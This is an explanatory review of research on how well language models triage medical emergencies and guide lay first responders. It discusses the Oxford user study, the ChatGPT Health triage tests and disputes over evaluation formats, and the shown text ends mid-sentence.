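# Reliability risks of language models as medical guidance for lay first responders

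## Lay first responders, triage and language models

A lay first responder is a person with little or no medical background who helps someone hurt or ill before professionals arrive. This is usually a relative or a passer-by, but it can also be a volunteer alerted by an app or a trainee partway through a first-aid course. Lay first responders can now get instructions from a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which writes a reply to whatever a person types or says. The reply comes within seconds and usually reads well, but it may be wrong, or it may be right but impossible for a frightened person to follow.

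### Who helps first, and what they learn

When someone's heart stops (cardiac arrest), the first person able to help is in the vast majority of cases a family member, friend or bystander, according to *The ERC Guidelines 2025 on Resuscitation for Everyone* (2025), a European Resuscitation Council brochure for the public. In *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 200 Scottish emergency calls in which a call handler coached the caller through CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, meaning chest compressions, sometimes with rescue breaths). The callers were most often the patient's wife or husband, and only 17 were strangers, so the person asking what to do is quite likely to be close to the patient.

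"Lay" and "bystander" differ slightly in meaning. The American cardiac arrest registry CARES counts anyone outside the official emergency response as a bystander, and that would include an off-duty nurse. A lay first responder has neither an official role nor a nurse's training.

Most of what lay first responders learn comes from resuscitation councils, the expert bodies that review the evidence and publish guidelines. Djärv, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 First Aid*, define first aid as a helping behaviour by anyone, for any emergency condition, including one's own. They ask every provider to check that the scene is safe, call the emergency number as soon as possible, and use only equipment or medicines they have been trained to use. After a first look for responsiveness and severe bleeding, the provider works through ABCDE: whether the airway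 is open (A); whether breathing is normal (B); whether there are signs of failing circulation, such as chest pain or cold, clammy skin (C); whether the person is newly confused or unresponsive (D, for disability); and whether the rest of the body, once exposed, shows other injuries (E).

Much first aid teaching covers what not to do. Djärv and colleagues warn against sweeping a finger blindly through a choking person's mouth, giving sugar by mouth to someone unresponsive, and, for untrained rescuers, entering the water after a drowning person. For cardiac arrest, however, they advise starting compressions without worrying about causing an injury. Correct advice for one condition can therefore do harm in another that looks similar. A drowsy person who is breathing normally should be placed on their side in the recovery position, but someone making agonal breaths, the irregular gasps that can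 continue after the heart has stopped, needs compressions instead.

The 2025 edition of the guidelines concentrates on life-threatening conditions and those that could progress to cardiac arrest. It leaves out several topics from the 2021 edition, including cooling burns, knocked-out teeth and chemicals in the eye.

### Triage and its two errors

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and who comes first when several need it. Hospitals commonly sort patients into five levels. In the Manchester system, which many European emergency departments use, the top level means immediate treatment and the lowest allows a wait of up to four hours. At home or by the roadside, the scale is coarser and what matters is the disposition, or chosen course of action: stay at home, see a doctor within two days, go to hospital now, or call an ambulance.

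A red flag is a sign that a condition may be life-threatening even if the person looks fairly well. It is often a combination of facts. Vomiting is usually not serious, but vomiting soon after a wasp sting can be a sign of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can close the airway. Djärv and colleagues list both the vomiting and the sting among the grounds for suspecting it. A responder who mentions only one of these facts leaves out the red flag without knowing it.

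Triage can go wrong in two directions. Under-triage rates a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage rates it as more urgent. As rates:

- under-triage rate = emergencies rated too low ÷ all emergencies
- over-triage rate = non-emergencies rated too high ÷ all non-emergencies

Published triage error rates are comparable only when they use the same denominator. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice and 50 of them have an emergency. An adviser with a 10% under-triage rate tells five of those 50 to wait. If the adviser also has a 20% over-triage rate and tells everyone it over-triages to call an ambulance, 190 of the other 950 people call unnecessarily. The ambulance service then gets 235 calls, of which 45 are for real emergencies. Some trauma services instead define over-triage as false alarms divided by all alarms, which gives the same adviser a rate of 81%.

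Neither rate means much alone. An adviser that answers "call an ambulance" to everything has an under-triage rate of zero, and is useless.

The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A missed heart attack can kill, while a false alarm typically means a needless journey, some hours of a crew's time, and perhaps a bill. If a missed emergency does harm M, a false alarm does harm F, and the chance of an emergency is p, then calling is the better choice whenever p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently whenever p is above F ÷ (F + M). If M is 99 times F, the responder should call at anything over a 1% chance. This is why a cautious adviser will, and should, send many people to hospital who turn out to be fine. F is larger where one ambulance covers a whole district, because a needless trip may leave someone else without it, so the sensible threshold there is higher.

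### The help that already exists

Lay first responders get live help mainly from the dispatcher, who answers the emergency call, sends help and coaches the caller. Dispatchers usually follow a protocol, a fixed sequence of questions and steps approved for an emergency. In the Scottish calls, the dispatcher first checked whether the patient was conscious and breathing normally, then told the caller to lay the patient flat and start compressions.

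Telephone CPR instruction works, but slowly. In that sample, 94% of patients received CPR, but the median time from recognising the arrest to the first compression was 151 seconds. Callers who thought the patient was too heavy took a median of 136 seconds to lay the patient flat, compared with 33 seconds for other callers. Communication problems affected 48% of calls, including bad lines and callers having to put the phone down to use their hands. The sample excludes the worst failures, in which the handler did not recognise the arrest or gave no instructions.

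Those failures are common in the wider literature. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 58 studies of real calls and cites refusal rates between 23.5% and 50.3%, caused by physical, emotional and language barriers. In one Taiwanese study it covers, dispatchers identified 6.3% of cardiac arrests caused by injury, compared with 42.0% of those with a medical cause. Small changes of wording also seem to matter. Australian callers agreed to CPR more readily when the dispatcher described it as about to happen than when the dispatcher asked if they were willing. Many emergency centres, especially in poorer countries, have no formal programme for coaching CPR.

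There is little evidence on telephone coaching for first aid outside cardiac arrest. In *Non-Resuscitative Telecommunicator-Assisted First Aid*, Birkun and Douma found only 22 quantitative studies of coaching for emergencies such as bleeding, choking and stroke. All had first authors in high-income countries, and only eight used data from real calls. Birkun and Douma could not establish how coaching affects patients, and in several studies dispatchers strayed from their protocols.

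First-aid apps, such as those from national Red Cross societies, offer fixed instructions that experts have checked in advance. Many work offline. However, the responder has to pick the right page and gets no follow-up questions.

In some countries, a dispatcher who suspects a cardiac arrest also sends an alert to the phones of nearby volunteers, who run to the patient, some of them fetching a defibrillator (a device that can restart the heart with a shock). The HeartRunner trial tested this in the Capital Region of Denmark by randomly assigning emergency calls to the standard response with or without a volunteer alert. ESC (2026), the European Society of Cardiology's release on the results, covers 2,060 suspected arrests. Where volunteers were three to nine minutes away, the alert raised bystander CPR from 75% to 86% and bystander defibrillation from 6% to 14%. Survival at 30 days did not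 improve, at 13% with the alert and 14% without. Where volunteers were closer still, survival was 15% with the alert and 17% without. Neither difference in survival was statistically significant.

The trial's leader, Fredrik Folke, suggests that volunteers had little time to make a difference because ambulances arrived in about seven minutes. That is plausible, but the trial cannot show whether it is correct. The trial also could not have detected a small benefit, because with roughly a thousand patients in each group and survival near 15%, chance alone can shift the difference by about three percentage points either way. By contrast, an observational study from the Australian state of Victoria (Tofte Gregers, Nehme and colleagues, 2025) found survival to hospital discharge 37% more likely when a volunteer arrived before the ambulance. But cases in which a volunteer arrives first may differ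 from the others in ways that statistical adjustment misses, and the randomized result deserves more weight for a city with fast ambulances.

Duke University's *RACE-CARS*, a broader American trial, was designed to randomize 50 North Carolina counties and to combine public CPR training, coaching by emergency operators and faster dispatch. It also fell short, with no increase in survival (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Community CPR and EMS intervention program did not increase survival*). The baseline for a language model is therefore a human system whose own effects are uncertain. These trials also show that responders can do more of the right things without more patients surviving, which is a reason for caution about any study that measures only the quality of a chatbot's answers.

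### How many people ask, and why a responder might

Asking a chatbot about health is now common. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health-policy organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had done so in the past year, most of them because they wanted quick advice. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each day, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks at least one a week. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, reports that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. This measures satisfaction, and people may also be satisfied with advice that is fluent but wrong.

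None of these figures measures emergency use. OpenAI's total includes between 1.6 and 1.9 million insurance queries a week, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). It is unknown how often someone types a question while helping a patient in an emergency.

There are hints about who might turn to a language model for medical guidance. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports, from OpenAI's data, that underserved rural communities in the United States send ChatGPT nearly 600,000 health messages a week. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care.

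The most obvious reason to ask a language model for help is that no ambulance will come, or that it will take hours. A caller who does not share a language with the dispatcher may also do better with a chatbot that handles both languages. Some people hesitate to involve the authorities, and the *Indian Society of Electrocardiology Position Statement on Improving CPR Awareness* lists fear of legal trouble among the things that hold bystanders back. A missing phone signal is a weaker reason, because most chatbots need a connection too, and only a model stored on the phone would work without one. A chatbot does not replace an emergency call when one is possible, because the dispatcher can send an ambulance.

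### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step: P(answer) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × … Developers set the function's billions of internal numbers by training it to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjust them so that its answers score well with human or automated raters. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. Some systems also use retrieval, looking up relevant text and giving it to the model before it answers. Some developers tie the model to a medical protocol, as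 with the CPR assistant ChatCPR.

No step in this procedure checks the finished sentence against the patient's condition. For anaphylaxis, Djärv and colleagues list adrenaline injections of 0.15 mg for children aged one to five, 0.3 mg for those aged six to twelve and 0.5 mg for adults. A sentence that gives the wrong dose for the patient's age reads just as smoothly as one that gives the right dose. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the case or in medical guidance. Errors also come from outdated text, because the European guidelines change every five years and the superseded versions stay online. The model chooses tokens partly at random, so two people who type the same question can get different advice.

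### From the scene to the action

A model's advice helps a patient only if six things go right in order. Suppose a man finds his wife gasping on the kitchen floor.

1. Observe. He has to notice that she does not respond and that the gasps are not normal breathing.
2. Describe. He has to put this into words. If he types "she's breathing but won't wake up", the most important fact is already lost.
3. Judge urgency. The model has to treat the case as a possible cardiac arrest, or ask the question that would reveal one. Researchers mostly test this step with vignettes, short written patient cases in which someone has already done the observing and describing.
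4. Instruct. The model has to give the correct steps in a usable order, starting with the emergency call.
5. Understand. He has to take in the instructions while panicking, and judge how far to trust them. Calibration would help him here: it is the match between how sure the model's answer sounds and how often such answers are right.
6. Act. He has to get her flat on her back and press hard enough, with the phone out of his hands. If the advice is wrong and he follows it anyway, that is over-reliance.

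The responder carries out four of the six steps and the model only two, which helps explain why, in a randomized study from Oxford, people using models did much worse than the same models working alone. Even if each step went right nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about 53% of the time (0.9^6). In practice the steps are not independent, and a good question at the third can make up for a poor description at the second. Dispatchers routinely ask such questions, for example whether the patient is breathing normally when the caller has said only that the patient is breathing.

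## What is lost between the responder and the model

A language model that handles a medical case well when given the whole case in writing can be much less useful to a person who has to describe that case to it. The main evidence for this is the Oxford study mentioned above, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,298 adults in the UK were given written cases and asked what they would do. The results show that information is lost when people describe a problem, and that more is lost when they read the reply.

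### The Oxford study

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed unanimously on which of five options was right for each: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering in each case and marked the red-flag ones. The cases included a common cold, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each also contained irrelevant details, such as diet and drinking habits, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

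Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone worked through up to two scenarios, and for each one they chose a disposition and named all the conditions they thought relevant. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list. Each group produced 600 responses.

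The researchers also gave each model the full text of each scenario 60 times, to see how well it performed with no person in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right disposition, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation the average was about 69%. The participants themselves then listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. So roughly 26 percentage points disappeared before the model replied, and at least another 34 between the reply and what the person wrote down. (The second figure is approximate, since a participant could also list a condition that the model never mentioned.)

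Part of the second loss came from participants choosing badly among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been.

The control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that the control group's success rate was about 45% to 48%. Bean and colleagues also report that the control group was 1.57 times more likely to name a red-flag condition.

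For a first responder, the disposition matters more than the name of the illness. No group using a model chose the right disposition more than 44.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and none differed significantly from the control group. All four groups, including the control group, tended to rate cases as less urgent than the doctors had.

Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Her warning seems fair, but people who relied on search engines chose the right level of care no more often than those who used a model, and on this measure the models neither helped nor did detectable harm.

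### What people typed and what came back

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either in reply to the model's questions or unprompted.

Some participants asked mostly closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A correct answer to such a question can omit a more dangerous cause. One participant seems to have held back details to check whether the model's suggestions fitted them.

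The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Small differences in wording or randomness in how the software picks tokens could explain this. Neither person could have known that a nearly identical message would produce the opposite answer.

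In another conversation, the model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. The participants all lived in the UK, where the number is 999. A small factual error like this could delay a first responder by minutes.

More detail did not always help. In two conversations, the model's first answer was right, but it added wrong suggestions after the participant gave more facts. In two others, the model expanded on a single word or phrase that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some participants noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it. Thirty transcripts are too few to estimate how often these things happen.

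### Exam questions and simulated patients

The usual tests of medical models would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions, and compared each model's score with the performance of the people using it, for every combination of model and scenario. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations, and higher than their score for choosing dispositions in 26. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

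The researchers also ran the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, telling it to play a patient with no medical knowledge. It consulted each of the three models about the scenarios, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

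A simulation that scores too high might still be useful if it showed which cases people find hard. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting human scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between two scenarios in simulation corresponds to a ten-point difference among people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for dispositions, and close to zero or slightly negative for conditions. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, so the uncertainty is wide, but these results do little to justify using simulated patients in place of real ones.

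### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using those models would do better.

The closest thing to a repeat is a Chinese trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. According to the registry record, it enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Veeva's listing of the same trial, *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, describes random assignment to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, or to a search engine. The investigators planned to compare participants' decisions with their unaided first guesses, with the model alone and with doctors. That design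 would show directly whether the gap persists with a later model.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with more encouraging results, but it tested a different task. In it, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to systems Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among those who also reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the system's list of five possible diagnoses included the right one 77.7% of the time. In a subset of 517 cases, the system was more accurate than clinicians who worked from the same transcripts.

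This suggests that ordinary people can give a model enough information, at least about their own everyday illnesses. But Breda and colleagues scored only the model's list, not what people understood or did after reading it. The model also had five guesses, which gave it more chances to be right than the roughly two that the Oxford models typically offered. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford drop largely to incomplete or misleading information from the participants. That does not fit the Oxford figures very well, since more than half of the drop came after the model had replied.

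Medical training may make a difference at that later point. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, reports that students' top diagnosis was correct in 77.5% of cases with a model and 32.4% without one. Medical students know which findings to mention and can judge a list of candidates. The cases were also unusual, including one that no student in the control group got right, so a model had more to add. Still, the result is consistent with part of the Oxford gap reflecting what the user knows, in which case a better model would not remove that part.

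There is no good evidence yet that the gap between a model alone and a lay person using it has narrowed since 2024, though some evidence suggests that the first half of the gap can be narrowed.

### Describing someone else

The Oxford participants answered as if they were the patient. Bean and colleagues first wrote the scenarios in the third person and switched to the second after small pilot studies. A first responder is usually describing someone else's symptoms. He cannot feel the pain, may not know what medicines the person takes, and cannot ask an unconscious person.

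The responder also has to notice the signs. The Oxford scenarios described them for the participants, who read the scenarios at home without the fear and urgency of a real emergency. The study's figures may therefore be optimistic for emergencies at the roadside or at home. However, some real emergencies are easier to judge than a written case, because the need for an ambulance is obvious when someone has collapsed.

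The responder's own observation matters most in cardiac arrest. *To explain or not to explain*, which describes the emergency line in Copenhagen, notes that the caller in a cardiac arrest is never the patient. Dispatchers there correctly identify about 75% of cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* similarly reports that up to 25% of arrests go unrecognised in the first emergency call. Dispatchers miss these arrests even though they are trained and can ask questions and listen to the caller's voice.

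Agonal breaths can mislead a caller, who may see the chest move and honestly say "yes, he's breathing", which wrongly suggests that CPR isn't needed. It helps when the dispatcher asks whether the breathing is normal, because the question prompts the caller to mention that the breaths are slow, noisy or far apart. If the caller is still unsure and the person is unresponsive, the answer should be treated as "no", because missing a cardiac arrest is far more dangerous than giving unnecessary compressions. A model that receives only typed text has no sound or images to check the caller's account against.

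*Analysis of performance of the new Bing chatbot* (Birkun, 2024) reports an early test of this kind of doubt. In May 2023, Birkun told Microsoft's Bing chatbot to act as an emergency dispatcher and played a bystander whose husband had collapsed. When the chatbot asked about breathing, Birkun answered "He is not breathing" in ten dialogues and "I'm not sure" in another ten.

*Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review by Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), summarises the results. When the caller was unsure, the chatbot did not reach CPR instructions in three of the ten dialogues. It suggested inapplicable or excessive actions in three, compared with one of ten when the caller said the man was not breathing. It also failed to ask whether he was breathing normally. Gendler and colleagues conclude that such a chatbot might be better than nothing where no dispatcher can coach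 CPR, but should not be considered reliable in a real emergency.

These numbers are out of date, because the model is more than three years old. They are also imprecise, since three failures in ten dialogues are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The design is still worth copying with current models, because a caller who says "I'm not sure" is more realistic than one who reports the decisive sign correctly.

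### Testing that starts too late

Most tests of medical models skip the step of turning a vague complaint into a usable description. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), for example, each message had to contain all the relevant clinical facts, and each model could reply only once. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, argue that high scores on such tests are weak evidence of safety at first contact, when the person may be vague, play down the symptoms or have already settled on a harmless explanation. They call the distance between that first message and a clinically usable account the "preformulation gap".

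In their opening example, someone typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" into ChatGPT in July 2026. The reply described food poisoning, recommended sips of fluid and bland food, listed warning signs, and only then asked questions, including one about major medical conditions. If the person has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting could be part of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. A tired, sick person who stops reading at the food advice won't reach the question that would reveal this risk.

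To see how common the pattern was, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that start with a short message in everyday language and reveal the important facts over later turns. The cases are the vomiting case, a 60-year-old with upper abdominal pain, a 25-year-old with stabbing chest pain, and a person with a swollen calf after a long journey, a possible sign of a blood clot. They ran each case once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and once more with a short added instruction to begin with the few questions most likely to change the urgency, correct unsafe plans, direct the person to the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

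In 9 of 12 runs without the instruction, the first reply gave home-care advice before the person had answered any questions. This happened in none of the runs with the instruction. The exception was the chest-pain case, where all three models opened with emergency warnings and questions even without the instruction. Because models seem to react to messages that sound alarming, they may be less reliable when someone types that a relative is "just drunk" and needs to sleep it off than when someone types that a relative has collapsed.

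The models generally recognised the dangerous facts once the person mentioned them. Without the instruction, they corrected an unsafe plan in eight of the nine runs in which the person stated one. In the ninth, the 60-year-old wrote "im foing to drink and sleep", and the model took this to mean water and approved of small sips. One model made the opposite error, calling the abdominal pain an emergency until proven otherwise before it knew where the pain was or how bad.

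Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is small. They chose the cases to illustrate the problem, ran each only once per condition, scored the transcripts themselves and had no human comparison. They also note that the models' final advice was usually cautious, so the results do not show that chatbots generally miss emergencies. But the argument about testing does not depend much on these numbers. The Oxford study supports it with far more data. In that study, the models' success at naming medical conditions fell by about a quarter when people had to describe the cases.

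### Whether follow-up questions would repair the loss

When people leave out important facts, the model can ask for them. The best evidence that this works comes from Breda and colleagues, who randomly assigned participants to five versions of their system. In one version the user led the conversation, much as in an ordinary chatbot. The other four asked for more information and were on average 27.6% more accurate. It made no significant difference whether the questions followed the standard medical interview or the model chose its own.

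People also seem willing to answer a model's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people to discuss their own health questions with two versions of a Google model, in random order. Participants rated the version that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than the standard one, but the researchers did not measure whether the advice was right.

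A model can ask more questions and still miss the most important one. Hua and colleagues ran two of their cases with a simulated patient who disclosed clinical facts only when asked, testing each case three times with an instruction to ask about urgency and three times without it. In the calf case, the long car journey came out in all six runs. In the vomiting case, the diabetes came out in one of three runs without the instruction and none of three with it before the patient disclosed the skipped insulin unasked, as scripted. The usual doubt about simulated patients applies, and three runs per condition are very few, but in these runs the instruction did not get the models to ask about diabetes.

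*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models doing triage in stages hold on to the first complaint and do not properly combine it with later information. If so, when a responder opens with "he's drunk", later answers may do little to change the model's assessment, even if the model asks good questions and the responder answers them well.

Better questioning also does nothing about the second loss in the Oxford study, between the model's reply and the person's conclusion. Even if it had raised the share of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition from 69% to 94.9%, participants would have been right in about 48% of cases if they had still listed one about half as often as the model mentioned it. That is roughly what the control group achieved without a model. To do clearly better than a search engine, the model would also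 have to give fewer suggestions, or make clearer which one matters and what to do about it.

An emergency leaves little time for an interview. One version of Breda and colleagues' system asked about location, onset, severity, what makes the symptoms better or worse, and risk factors, over up to six turns. Someone kneeling beside an unconscious stranger cannot answer most of that, and in a cardiac arrest every exchange delays the first chest compression. The questions worth asking are ones the responder can answer by looking and whose answers would change what he does next. The dispatcher's two opening questions, whether the person is conscious and whether they are breathing normally, meet both conditions.

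Even with perfect communication, the model could still misjudge how urgent a case is. Given the complete case, the models in the Oxford study chose the right disposition only 56.3% of the time. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's health product under-triaged more than half of the emergencies.

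## Missed red flags and wrong urgency

In a widely publicized finding, ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of emergencies. That figure comes from only two medical conditions, and it changes a good deal when researchers give a model the same cases in a different format.

### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing ChatGPT Health on 9 January 2026, two days after OpenAI launched it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variations. These changed the patient's race and sex, and included or left out an obstacle to getting care and another person's opinion of how serious the problem was. For each of the 960 responses, the model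 had to pick one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor within weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for the emergency department now.

Three physicians independently set the correct answers and agreed closely. They settled on a single urgency level for half of the vignettes and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other half. Only four of the single-answer vignettes were emergencies. Each of these was tested in 16 variations, and the model chose level C in 33 of the 64 responses (51.6%).

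The four emergency vignettes came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so the headline error rate mostly reflects the case of one man with asthma. The 64 responses do not represent 64 separate emergencies, because the variations of a vignette share all their clinical facts.

The man is 36, and four uses of his rescue inhaler have not relieved his wheezing. In the version with measurements, the carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly raised. This is a red flag because breathing hard normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a rise suggests he is tiring. The model described it as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and he was "still speaking in full sentences". Reasonable suspicion of an emergency should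 be enough to treat it as one, without waiting for proof.

The model still under-triaged the asthma case in 13 of 16 responses with measurements, compared with 15 of 16 without them. In the ketoacidosis case, all five errors came from the version with blood results, where some explanations cited individual values that were still normal as reassuring.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the model on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. None of its 128 responses under-triaged the emergency. The researchers suggest that the model recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger depends on how an illness will progress. This is plausible, but comparing two such conditions with four classic ones cannot establish it. If it is true, the model is most reliable when a bystander is most likely to call an ambulance anyway.

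The model also overestimated urgency, telling 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. Its answers seem to cluster in the middle of the scale. When the physicians accepted either C or D, it chose C 72.7% of the time. The scale has no ambulance option, so the study cannot show whether the model would tell someone to call one rather than drive.

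A safeguard for suicidal patients also worked erratically. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to the American crisis line, but it appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old man who had a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the message also gave normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

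### How much of the error comes from the answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that people do not use chatbots this way. The test prompt required the model to answer with a single letter, rely only on the message, and ask no clarifying questions.

Researchers wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each of five models, 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times allowing free text. The correct advice was emergency care. When they had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, and their other answers were less urgent. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

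An earlier version of the paper concluded from results like these that natural conversation restores accurate triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn that claim because their own stricter test contradicted it. They had a language model rewrite the original 60 vignettes in a patient's words without adding or removing facts. A physician checked every rewrite, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. They then tested six models on the cases in four formats.

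| Wording and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged | Asthma without measurements, sent to emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% | 4 of 12 |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% | 1 of 6 |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% | 0 of 12 |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% | 2 of 12 |

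This time, free-text answers looked worse. The models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes 17% of the time with the original prompt, 50% when they answered a patient's message in prose, and 21% when they answered the same message by choosing a letter.

The scoring is part of the explanation. Two of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and converted each prose answer to a letter. Every answer on the emergency vignettes that they marked as under-triage got a C. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the typical answer said that this looked like ketoacidosis, that the patient should check glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. A patient who follows all of that advice may well be in hospital the same evening, but he may not be if he acts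 only on "be seen today". The judges' instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. Of the 48 prose answers on the emergency vignettes, 34 made going to hospital conditional in a similar way.

The paper also acknowledges a limit of its design. Each format produces a new answer, so a difference between formats combines any change in the advice with any change in how the judges scored it.

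The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. On the original prompts, six other models missed 17%, and every miss was on the asthma vignette without measurements. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They point out that it missed only one of the four emergency vignettes in their plainest variation (a white man, with no one else's opinion and no obstacle to care). That comparison overstates ChatGPT Health's performance, because the plain variation of the asthma case without measurements happened to be the only one of 16 in which it chose D.

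The asthma result still holds. When the prompt included no measurements, which is the version closest to what a bystander could type, at most a third of the answers in any format recommended the emergency department. Physicians disagree about whether the other answers were wrong. The three physicians in the original study called the case an emergency, while the physician who audited the answers for the reply, and co-wrote it, considered same-day care appropriate and safe. The three physicians' standard seems better for a responder who can't take measurements and sees that an inhaler isn't working, since an asthma attack can worsen quickly.

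The reply is also right that a single exchange is a poor test of triage. The models asked the patient a question in 37% of their prose answers, but no one replied. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a test with scripted patient replies.

### Where urgency gets lost inside a model

In a related study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the point inside a model at which the format makes a difference. They used the same 60 cases on three small open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained a simple classifier to separate emergencies from other cases using only the numbers inside the model at a given point in the text. They scored the classifier by the chance that it ranks a random emergency above a random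 non-emergency, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

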